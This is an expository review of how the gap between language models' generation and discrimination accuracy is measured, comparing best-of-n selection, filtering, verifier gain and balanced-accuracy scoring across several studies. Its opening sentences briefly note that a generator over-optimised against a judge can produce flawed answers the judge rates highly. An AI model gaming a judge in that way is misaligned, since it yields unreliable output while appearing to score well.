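One possibility is that the judge prefers wrong answers to correct ones. Saunders and colleagues mention that this can happen when a generator has been optimised too strongly against a judge and so produces flawed answers that the judge rates highly. That does not apply here, but a model may also favour answers that contain its own misconceptions.

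The model may also have failed to make a valid choice. Jiang and colleagues gave such outputs the score of the worst of the four candidates, so on right/wrong tasks the model got credit only if all four were correct. They call this lenient because an invalid answer in the generation phase scores zero. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), in which GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose among four options, is stricter and counts every invalid choice as wrong. For measuring judgement, the neutral rule would be to replace an invalid choice with a random one. Both papers' rules give a lower D than this would.

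For LLaMA-2 7B on TriviaQA, 25.8% of the choices were invalid. If the questions with invalid choices were typical, picking randomly on them would have been right about 37% of the time and raised the score by up to 9.6 points. The scoring rule could account for more than half of the 16.9-point deficit. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because at most 27% of the valid choices were correct, compared with about 37% for random picks. When the model had to write out its chosen answer instead of giving a number, D rose to 29.3%, even though slightly more of its outputs were invalid.

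The same rule could hide an advantage. LLaMA-2 70B had a gap of +2.2 points on GSM8K even though it made an invalid choice 13.3% of the time, and random picks in those cases could have added as much as 6 points. Jiang and colleagues say that the average rate of invalid outputs was often below 5% and did not affect their overall findings. But when G is 50%, even a 5% rate can subtract up to 2.5 points, which is more than most of the positive gaps they measured.

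### What follows from the null hypothesis

Jiang and colleagues' null hypothesis was that a model is no better at discrimination than at generation. Failing to reject it does not show that it is true, because the model may be better at discrimination by a margin too small to detect with the available questions (MT-Bench had only 160). Their tests were also one-sided, so they could not establish that a model is worse at discrimination than at generation.

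If they had started from the opposite assumption, that discrimination is slightly better, many of the same results would not have rejected that either. Of the 55 differences, 28 are positive, 25 are negative and two are zero. This fits their cautious wording that models are "not reliably better", but not the stronger claim that models judge worse than they write.

The pattern also differs between weak and strong models. Jiang and colleagues single out four models as among the strongest: the two 70B models from the LLaMA-3 family, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. These four account for 15 of the results, and 14 of those are positive. The gaps are small, but they suggest that the sign depends on the model's ability.

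### Easier choices

Jiang and colleagues tested whether better prompting would help. They gave three LLaMA-2 chat models two or three times as many worked examples, added explanations to the examples and, for one model, reworded the prompt. The gaps remained small or negative.

Making the wrong answers easier to recognise had a much larger effect. On TriviaQA, they replaced each wrong candidate with the correct answer to a different question, so a question about a person might be paired with the name of a river. D then exceeded G by a large margin. On GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100, which improved the gap for every model they tested. These changes raise the judge's pairwise accuracy without affecting the generator's answers or G. The original gaps therefore reflect how hard it is for a model to recognise its own mistakes, rather than a general inability to choose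 between answers.

Supplying the true answer can also make the choice easier. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models represent the past, models chose between the true answer and a wrong answer they had written themselves. All the reasoning models could reject their own wrong answers. *Chronologic* contrasts this with research from 2024 that found models better at generating than at understanding. But the result does not contradict *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, where a model chooses only among four of its own answers, all of which may be wrong.

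Two older models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, did better than the rest without any such help, with gaps of +4.2 to +6.0 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Both learned partly by filling in missing passages instead of only predicting the next word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word training may contribute to the other models' weak discrimination, but they warn that the Flan models also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

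### Reasoning models

All the models in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* date from 2024 or earlier, and none is one of the later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with two reasoning models on 256 competition mathematics problems. QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each problem, picked the best from each group of 16, and then chose among the four winners.

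A single solution was correct 60.0% of the time, and the model's final pick was correct 72.1% of the time. This GD gap of +12.1 points is far larger than any in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. At least one of the 64 solutions was correct for 85.2% of the problems, so the model achieved 48% of the possible improvement over a single solution.

Not all of the 12.1-point gain is evidence of good judgement, however. A majority vote among the 64 solutions was right 68.4% of the time, so it would have gained 8.4 of those points without a judge. A model that sees many answers can simply count them, and *GenSelect* prompted it to group the solutions by their final answers. Counting doesn't help with two candidates, which is another advantage of n = 2 for measuring judgement alone.

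Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, applied the method to three sizes of the Qwen3 model, with eight candidates per question. When each model chose among its own answers, the results on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and a programming benchmark (LiveCodeBench) were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Task | G | Majority vote | D | pass@8 | Headroom recovered |
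|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 45.4 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 70.0 | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 72.1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 76.3 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 73% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | LiveCodeBench | 33.5 | n/a | 34.7 | 45.6 | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench | 52.0 | n/a | 55.0 | 66.3 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench | 55.8 | n/a | 58.3 | 67.0 | 22% |

With two more mathematics competitions included, all 12 gaps are positive, ranging from 0.4 to 15.4 points. The larger models again recover more of the headroom. The gains on programming are modest, perhaps partly because programs rarely match word for word, so the judge can't count votes.

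The smallest model's weak result is weak evidence of what it could learn. Further training on choosing between solutions raised its score on AIME 2024 from 48.8% to 65.0%, while the original model still wrote the candidates and G stayed the same. The new score is close to that of the majority vote, so the training may partly have taught the model to count how often each answer appears.

Liu (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding in *LLMs as a Jury* that a model cannot adjudicate its own outputs. The much larger Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidates per question, and a single model then scored them. The highest-scoring candidate was less accurate than the majority vote on five of seven benchmarks, equally accurate on one and 0.1 points more accurate on the other. But Liu compared it with the vote, not with a single sample, so the GD gap may still have been positive. The judge also scored the candidates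 one at a time, which did worse than direct comparison in the experiments by Singh and colleagues.

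## Scoring discrimination by filtering answers

Best-of-n makes the judge pick one answer even if it would reject all of them. An experimenter can instead discard the answers that the judge rejects and define D as the accuracy of the rest.

### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* uses filtering to study self-improvement, in which a model writes answers, filters them by its own verdicts and trains on those that remain. This can only help if the remaining answers are better than the original set. The paper calls this difference in quality the generation-verification gap, so a better judge makes the gap larger here, unlike in *Weaver*. Measuring the gap before any training excludes other effects of training. In one experiment, accuracy after training rose by more than the gap because the model had also learnt to write its answers in the format that the grader required.

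The paper illustrates the gap with a question about somebody who earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. Of five sampled answers, three give the correct $10, one gives $6 and one gives $8. The judge accepts two of the correct answers and the $8 one. Accuracy rises from 3/5 (60%) among all the answers to 2/3 (66.7%) among the accepted ones, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The gap is positive despite the judge's two mistakes because the judge accepts a larger share of the correct answers (two thirds) than of the wrong ones (half).

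A gap of 6.7 points means more for a generator at 90% than for one at 60%. *Mind the Gap* therefore also defines a relative gap, which divides by the distance to a perfect score:

relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

In the example, this is 6.7 / 40, or about 17%. The relative gap resembles the share of headroom recovered, except that its denominator includes questions the generator can never solve.

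The paper defines the relative gap as the average of this ratio over all questions, but its published figures do not all seem to follow that definition. When Qwen-1.5 72B judged its answers to GSM8K with one-word verdicts, the gap was 4.84 points and G was 74.55%. Dividing the average gap by the average distance to 100% gives 19.0%, which matches the reported relative gap. When the model reasoned in writing before each verdict, the same calculation gives 13.9%, but the paper reports 21.8%. Most of the other models show the same pattern, so relative gaps are hard to compare across judging methods.

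### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define a similar measure, verifier gain, as the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which best-of-n also approaches as n grows:

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In the running example, 80 of every 100 answers are correct and 20 are wrong. The judge accepts 68 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 68/78 = 0.872. The gain is +0.072, and the relative gain is 0.072 / 0.20 = 0.36.

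The same judge gained only 0.056 when it chose between two answers. Verifier gain is larger because it is calculated as if the generator kept sampling until the judge accepted an answer. With two answers, the judge rejects both on 4.8% of the questions, and a random pick between two rejected answers is correct 55% of the time. Further sampling would raise accuracy on those questions to 87%, which accounts for the whole difference.

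Sampling until an answer is accepted, with no limit on the number of tries, need not take many samples. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number is 1 / (pt + (1 − p)f). In the running example this is 1.28, fewer than the two that best-of-2 always needs. The paper also proves that, for a single question and under weak assumptions, sampling until acceptance beats best-of-n when both use the same average number of samples.

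There is a simple conversion between the two gaps. With q again standing for the share of all answers that the judge accepts,

filtering gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / q

The numerator is the best-of-2 gap, so when two judges have the same gap, the stricter one, with the smaller q, has the larger filtering gain. At p = 0.80, the judge from the previous section that accepts 35% of correct answers and no wrong ones has the same best-of-2 gap as the judge in the running example, +0.056, but its filtering gain is +0.20. It needs 3.6 samples per question on average.

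### Filtering within questions or across them

When questions differ in difficulty, an experimenter can compute the accuracy of the accepted answers for each question and average the results, or pool the accepted answers to all questions and compute a single accuracy.

Suppose a generator always solves 80% of the questions and never solves the other 20%, and the judge has the usual t = 0.85 and f = 0.50. As with best-of-2, choosing between answers to the same question can't help, so filtering within questions leaves the gap at zero. Pooled precision still rises by 0.072, to 0.872, because the judge rejects half of the answers to the unsolvable questions and only 15% of the others.

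The pooled gain is real for a system that may leave questions unanswered, because its users have more reason to trust the answers they get. A system that has to answer everything doesn't get this gain, because on an unsolvable question the generator would keep sampling until the judge accepted a wrong answer.

Lu and colleagues assume that the generator has some chance of producing a correct answer, but the pooled and within-question calculations can still give different results. If the generator solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the same judge's gain is 0.118 with pooling and 0.080 within questions. Whenever t and f are the same for every question and t exceeds f, the pooled gain is at least as large as the within-question gain.

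*Mind the Gap* filters answers within each question. Lu and colleagues calculate precision from the accuracy, t and f for a whole benchmark, so their verifier gain is pooled across questions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the nearly identical name "verification gain" for a measure that filters within each question.

Filtering within questions needs a rule for cases where the judge rejects every answer. Zhou and colleagues use the unfiltered answers in these cases. The formula in *Mind the Gap* is undefined for them, but some of the paper's experiments avoid them by setting a separate threshold for each question, for example to keep roughly the top 30% of answers. This only requires the judge to rank answers to the same question, whereas a fixed threshold also requires its scores to be comparable across questions. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, using the same kind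 of score, the gap was +5.3 points with a separate threshold for each question and −0.5 with a fixed one.

### Model size

*Mind the Gap* measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The main experiments used only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, because instruction training could confound the results.

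These are the results for the Qwen-2 family on GSM8K. The models reasoned in writing, scored each answer from 1 to 10 and accepted those with at least 8:

| Model size (parameters) | G | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | +0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | +2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | +2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | +2.1 | 14.3% |

The paper reports that, with suitable judging methods, the relative gap grows steadily with pre-training compute, while the absolute gap shows no clear trend. In the Qwen-1.5 family, however, the relative gap fell from 6.9% for the 4B model to 5.5% for the 7B model with the same judging method.

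A growing relative gap does not necessarily mean that larger models are better judges. The judge from the running example, with t and f held constant, would produce these results:

| p | Filtering gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.098 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | +0.130 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | +0.072 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | +0.020 | 0.40 |

With the same judge, the relative gain rises with the generator's accuracy, while the absolute gain rises and then falls. Better generation therefore probably explains part of the trend in *Mind the Gap*, but it doesn't explain all of it. If all questions were equally hard, an increase in G from 26% to 82% could at most triple the relative gap of an unchanged judge, but the relative gap in the Qwen-2 family grew ninefold.

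The paper also concludes that small models can't improve themselves, since their gaps are zero or negative with nearly all judging methods. Its detailed GSM8K results support this for only one of the three models it names. Qwen-1.5 0.5B had a negative gap in six of eight variants, but Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap in seven of eight, and Llama-2 7B had no negative gaps. All three models had gaps below one point whenever they reasoned in writing before judging.

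### Facts and puzzles

The gap was nearly zero on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering changed this by less than 0.3 percentage points. *Mind the Gap* suggests that recognising a correct fact takes the same knowledge as stating it.

Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and found that the models could tell whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce it themselves. This differs from the filtering result but is compatible with it, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be judged, whereas filtering can only keep answers the model has written.

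Most models again had gaps near zero on small sudoku puzzles, even though these are much easier to check than to solve. The exception was Qwen-2 72B, whose accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% with filtering. *Mind the Gap* suggests that checking a sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, and that the models' training data probably contained far less sudoku checking than mathematics checking.

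### Different generators and judges

To separate the two roles, *Mind the Gap* also had models judge one another's answers. These are the gaps for the Qwen-2 family on GSM8K, in percentage points, when the judge's score was the probability it gave to the verdict "Correct":

| Generator | Judge: 0.5B | Judge: 1.5B | Judge: 7B | Judge: 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +3.4 | +8.4 | +13.4 | +24.9 |
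| 1.5B | +5.2 | +5.3 | +11.8 | +21.6 |
| 7B | +4.9 | +5.3 | +4.7 | +11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

Larger judges mostly produce larger gaps, and larger generators mostly produce smaller ones. The paper attributes the second pattern to mistakes that are harder to detect, but better generators also leave less room for improvement. As a share of each generator's distance from 100%, the 72B judge's gaps are 34%, 42%, 49% and 13%, from the smallest generator to the largest, so the decline appears only when the 72B model judges its own answers. But the 7B judge also does much worse on the 72B model's answers (5%) than on its own (20%), so self-judging is probably not the only cause.

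Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence that strong generators make mistakes that are harder to spot. They tested 15 models as both generators and judges. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. These shares count only wrong answers, so they aren't affected by how much room a generator has to improve. In case studies, weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to build a coherent argument on an early mistake.

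Filtering therefore raised scores most for generators of low to medium ability. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

### Judging a model's own answers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, general knowledge and science. Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from a judge in the same family, and most from judges in other families. More accurate models did not gain more from judging themselves.

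Part of this pattern may come from the metric, because verifier gain does not correct for how many wrong answers there are to remove. A strong model that judges itself has few, but many of the other families' models are weaker and produce more.

Lu and colleagues also found that stronger models accept more of their own wrong answers, and not because they have less room for improvement. They suspect a bias towards familiar reasoning, since judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. But when a model judges itself, a stronger judge is also a stronger generator, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators' mistakes are harder to detect. A cleaner test would give the same answers to two equally capable judges, one from the generator's family and one from another.

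The gains were larger for mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions that mainly require knowledge. They were also small for matrix multiplication, perhaps because there is no obvious way to check the product without recomputing it.

### Predicted and actual gains

Lu and colleagues checked whether verifier gain predicts the benefit of resampling. They tested every combination of generator and judge among 12 of the models. The generator tried each problem until the judge accepted an answer, up to nine times. If the judge rejected all nine answers, the last one counted.

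The actual gains followed the predicted pattern, with self-judgement again helping least, although the results were noisy where the gains were small. Lu and colleagues conclude that one round of judging is enough to predict the benefit of resampling. The check supports using verifier gain to compare these three settings, but it gives weaker support for the size of any particular gain. Resampling works within each question, while the prediction pools all questions, so the prediction is likely to be too high on benchmarks that mix very easy and very hard questions. In the example with unsolvable questions, the predicted gain is 0.072 and the actual gain is zero.

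### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*Mind the Gap* finds that larger models gain more from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues find almost no such gains for the strongest families in their study, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models. They point out that *Mind the Gap* tested older models, and that older families in their own data, such as Llama3 and Qwen2.5, also gain more.

They suggest two reasons. Newer models may already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a separate check to find. Their later training may also have made their answers less varied, so sampling again tends to produce the same answer.

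The second reason would explain why resampling brings little benefit, but not why the calculated verifier gain is small. Pooled precision depends only on p, t and f, and it can exceed p even if every sample for a question is identical. When p is well below 1, a small verifier gain means the judge accepts wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. Self-checking could cause this, because a model that missed a mistake while solving the problem may well miss it again. In line with this, Lu and colleagues found that the later training of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 made the models accept more of their own wrong answers. But that training also made them more accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-checking.

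The disagreement is also smaller than it looks because the studies report different quantities. Verifier gain is an absolute difference, and *Mind the Gap* found no clear trend in the absolute gap either. Its trend is in the relative gap and comes from base models. When the paper repeated some of the tests on models trained to follow instructions, the relative gap no longer grew steadily with model size in two of the three families.

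## Scoring discrimination by accuracy on given answers

Best-of-n and filtering both score the answers that remain after the judge chooses. A simpler and more common method scores the judge's verdicts. The experimenter shows the judge some answers, measures the fraction it classifies correctly, and subtracts the generator's accuracy.

### Errors caught and correct answers rejected

Suppose the judge sees the model's own answers. A verdict is right if the judge accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, so

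accuracy = pt + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Subtracting G, which is p, and rearranging gives

accuracy − G = (1 − p)(1 − f) − p(1 − t)

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong and rejected, and the second is the share that are correct and rejected. The gap is therefore the errors caught minus the correct answers rejected.

Of every 100 answers in the running example, the judge catches 10 of the 20 errors and rejects 12 of the 80 correct answers. Its accuracy is 0.78 and the gap is −0.02. Yet the same judge raised the quality of the answers by 0.056 when it chose between two and by 0.072 when it filtered them. Those two gains are positive whenever t exceeds f. The accuracy gap is positive only if

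(1 − f) / (1 − t) > p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.80, the judge would have to be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one, but it is 3.3 times as likely.

A judge that accepts every answer is right whenever the answer is correct, so its accuracy is p and its gap is zero. It has no skill, but it scores higher on this measure than the judge in the running example. With a weak generator, a judge that rejects every answer scores higher still. At p = 0.20, its accuracy is 0.80 and its gap is +0.60.

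The table shows the judge from the running example with generators of different ability. The last column compares this judge with one that always gives whichever verdict is more often right.

| p | Accuracy | Accuracy − G | Accuracy − best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.570 | +0.370 | −0.230 |
| 0.50 | 0.675 | +0.175 | +0.175 |
| 0.80 | 0.780 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.815 | −0.085 | −0.085 |

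For questions with only two possible answers, the accuracy gap measures a change in the quality of answers. Rejecting one answer means choosing the other, so the accuracy of the verdicts is also the accuracy of the final answers. In the running example, switching every rejected answer would lower accuracy from 80% to 78%. With open questions, rejecting an answer doesn't supply the right one, so the gap compares the accuracy of verdicts with the accuracy of answers.

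### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2

Any constant verdict has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The judge in the running example scores 0.675, which is 0.125 below G. If the judge's t and f stay the same, balanced accuracy doesn't change with p, but G does. Balanced accuracy minus G would then be +0.475 at p = 0.20 and −0.225 at p = 0.90.

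This judge's pairwise accuracy is also 0.675, because balanced accuracy and pairwise accuracy are equal for a judge that only accepts or rejects. Balanced accuracy can therefore replace a in the formula for choosing between two answers, assuming that the judge has the same t and f on the generator's answers to each question as on the test answers.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write programs that check solutions to 222 tasks. They report t − f, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, as a percentage. When every model used the same agent software, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1. Its programs accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. About 69% of all the test solutions are invalid, so a program that rejected everything would classify about 69% of them correctly but score 0. Such programs were common, and they accounted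 for 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected valid solutions in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed.

Plain accuracy can also rank judges in the wrong order. In *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "False" almost every time and had an accuracy of 62.7%, while GLM-4.6V-106B had 47.9%. Their balanced accuracies, 50.2% and 55.0%, reverse the order.

Balanced accuracy still doesn't distinguish a lenient judge from a strict one. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 model-written proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 66.9% and rejected 65.0%. Claude has the higher balanced accuracy, at 67.2% against 66.0%. Kong and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of the two rates, which stays closer to the lower one, and GPT-5.2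 leads on it by 65.9% to 54.4%. They found that stronger generators were generally better at rejecting invalid proofs, but Claude wrote the second-best undergraduate proofs and rejected the smallest share of invalid ones.

### Two definitions of the verification score

Davidson and colleagues define generation as the average probability that a model gives the correct answer, which is G. For verification, they let α be the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

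verification score = (1 − α)t + α(1 − f)

Their correction for guessing, the score of the likelier constant verdict, is then max(α, 1 − α).

α depends on who proposes the answers. In the "search-engine" lens, users propose them, so α describes the users and can take any value. In the self-improvement lens, the model samples the answers itself, so α is 1 − G. The verification score is then the model's accuracy in judging its own answers, and they define the gap as this score minus G, with no separate correction for guessing.

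When p is at least 0.5, however, subtracting G already makes that correction. The best constant verdict is then "correct", which scores p, so the last two columns of the earlier table agree. The −0.02 in the running example shows that the judge is slightly less accurate than one that accepts everything, not that the model judges worse than it writes. When p is below 0.5, the two subtractions give different results. At p = 0.20, the judge's accuracy is 0.37 above G but 0.23 below that of a judge that rejects everything.

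Davidson and colleagues add that drawing several samples per question leads from the self-improvement lens to best-of-n. But the two gaps can still have opposite signs, as in the running example (−0.02 and +0.056).

### Recognising a fact before stating it

The experiments in *The Future of Facts* mainly use the search-engine lens, with equal weight for correct and wrong proposals, so the verification score is balanced accuracy. Davidson and colleagues created 150 facts in six areas, including medicine and politics. One is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models on ten differently worded sentences per fact. They used one model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

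The training sentences contained no questions. After each training pass, the researchers asked the models to name the cure and to judge a proposed one. They asked both whether the proposal was correct and whether it was incorrect, because models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes. As a control, the researchers offered invented answers to real questions, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria.

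Verification came before generation in all eight models. The gap usually shrank as both scores approached their maximum, although it persisted throughout training in Phi-4 Mini. At some stages, verification was well above chance while generation was near zero, a difference that no correction for guessing can remove. One explanation Davidson and colleagues offer is that a verdict is a choice between two words, whereas an answer requires a whole sequence of correct ones.

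Verification also lasted longer. When the researchers went on to train the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed while verification declined more gradually.

After training on sentences with replaced answers, the models began to state the new answers but accepted both the new and the old ones as correct. An experimenter who used outdated answers as the wrong candidates would therefore measure much worse verification than one who used random names. Commercial models showed a weaker form of the same confusion with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American song chart. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten.

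### Commercial models and the choice of correction

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024. These were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning lottery numbers. They made the wrong candidates by altering the true values, for instance by changing the points in a basketball score. Their published gap is balanced accuracy minus G, averaged over the three sets, without a correction for guessing. The last two columns below apply the two corrections from the first section, subtraction and rescaling, with scores below chance counted as 0 when rescaling:

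| Model | G | Balanced accuracy | Published gap | Gap after subtracting 0.5 | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | +0.28 | −0.22 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | +0.39 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | +0.18 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | +0.31 | −0.19 | −0.02 |

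Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. After rescaling, all six gaps are within four points of zero and that pattern disappears. The published gap is hard to interpret. For example, GPT-5.4 nano has the largest gap in the table, although it stated almost no facts correctly and its verdicts were worse than chance. Its generation score of zero is also partly due to refusals, because it declined many of the open questions but none of the requests for a verdict.

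The rescaled results are what we would expect if each model knew some facts and guessed about the rest. A model that knows 45% of the facts would state 45% of them and get 45% + 55%/2 = 72.5% of balanced verdicts right. GPT-5.4 scored 73%. So, on average, these models may recognise few facts that they can't also state.

However, some real gaps are not visible in the average. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated 50% of the scores correctly, accepted 80% of the correct proposals and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy of 0.84 becomes 0.68 after rescaling, which is still 18 points above its generation accuracy. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the practical benefit with two people who disagree about a score, one of whom is right. If the model judges both claims and its mistakes on them are independent, it accepts only the correct one 70% of the time and only the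 wrong one 2.4% of the time.

More reasoning did not reliably improve the verdicts. When the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini was raised from low to medium, the share of correct proposals it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of wrong ones it rejected fell from 54% to 43%. Balanced accuracy rose by only four points because the model had mostly become more likely to accept any proposal, correct or wrong.

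### Why filtering found no gap for facts

*Mind the Gap* found almost no benefit from filtering answers to Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen these facts often enough to generate the answers as well as they could verify them. Even the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly, but this explanation could still be right if the model knew almost every fact either well or not at all, because neither kind of fact would produce a gap between generation and verification.

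But filtering can only keep answers the model has written, so the two studies could disagree even if many facts were at an intermediate stage. Suppose a model recognises 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, but never produces a correct answer. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90 and its generation score is zero, so the gap is +0.90 under the search-engine lens and zero under filtering.

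The model also generated the wrong answers in *Mind the Gap* itself, so it was more likely to judge them correct than it would be with wrong answers supplied by an experimenter. The results on Natural Questions therefore don't show that models can't recognise facts they can't state.

### Choosing, separate verdicts and free answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared three formats on the same questions. In the first, the model sees all the options and chooses one. In the second, it sees one option at a time and judges whether it is correct. It gets credit for a question only if it judges every option correctly. In the third, it writes its own answer without seeing any options.

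On difficult problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 52% correctly in free form and judged every option correctly, one at a time, on about 50%. It scored much higher when it could choose among the options. Discrimination minus generation is therefore about −2 points if discrimination is scored by the separate judgments, but large and positive if it is scored by multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues also found that choosing was far easier for models of several sizes, both on MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. The other two formats gave similar scores, although smaller models did worse on the separate judgments than on free answers.

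A model can have similar averages in two formats but succeed on different questions. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The π between separate verdicts and correctly graded free answers was 0.43. With averages this close to 50%, the two formats must have given the same result on about 72% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance.

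Requiring every verdict to be right also makes the score depend on the number of options. If the judge from the running example accepts or rejects each option independently, and picks at random when several options tie, it gets these scores:

| Test, with one correct option | Judge | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two options | 0.675 | 0.500 |
| Choose among four options | 0.403 | 0.250 |
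| Judge four options separately, all verdicts right | 0.106 | 0.063 |

With ten options, the judge would get every verdict right on only 0.2% of the questions. Adding options lowers this score without affecting the score for free answers, so the two scores are similar in the experiments partly because of the test design.

Chandak and colleagues argue that verification is harder than choosing because a perfect verifier can also choose, by checking each option and picking the one it accepts. A perfect chooser can't always verify, because it relies on the guarantee that one option is correct and has no way to reject a single wrong answer. The argument concerns perfect judges, so it doesn't determine how far apart a real model's scores on the two tasks will be.

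Options can also reveal the answer by themselves. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would get 10%. In one question about a change in entropy, the correct option was "0" and all the others had a unit after the number. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in this benchmark, which may have made them easier to distinguish from the correct ones.

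An ordinary correction for guessing does not account for such clues. A model that chooses correctly 70% of the time has a rescaled score of 0.67 if the baseline is 10%, but only 0.49 if it is 41%. The second score may be too low, because the small model was trained specifically to spot these clues. Without that training, the same model got 23%, and a model that can also see the question may not use the clues at all.

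### Comparing models with people

A model can also choose between a true answer and wrong answers that the experimenter supplies. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way on 13 language datasets. The models wrote responses, which human raters marked as acceptable or not. In a separate task, the models picked the true response from a set of candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at choosing.

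The hypothesis that West and colleagues tested concerns how models differ from people, although this result is often taken to mean that models generate better than they discriminate. A model can fit the hypothesis even if its D is higher than its G. In one of their image tests, the generator Midjourney produced a suitable picture for 85.0% of captions, and the best version of the image-recognition model CLIP picked the right picture from two in 87.5% of cases. This counts in favour of the paradox because people picked the right picture 92.9% of the time. The 2.5-point difference is weak evidence about the GD gap, because different models filled the two roles and a random choice would be right half the time.

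The difficulty of the wrong candidates had a much larger effect. GPT-4 recognised the correct summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong candidates summarised other articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle factual changes. As with the easier wrong answers in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, the change affects D but not G, and here it moves the gap between them by 81 points.

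### Reporting the two error rates

Zhou and colleagues separately report how often judges accept correct answers and how often they reject wrong ones. For each problem and generator, they showed the judge eight answers, four correct and four wrong where possible. They counted a missing or unusable verdict as half an acceptance and half a rejection. This avoids the problem in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, where the treatment of invalid choices could lower D.

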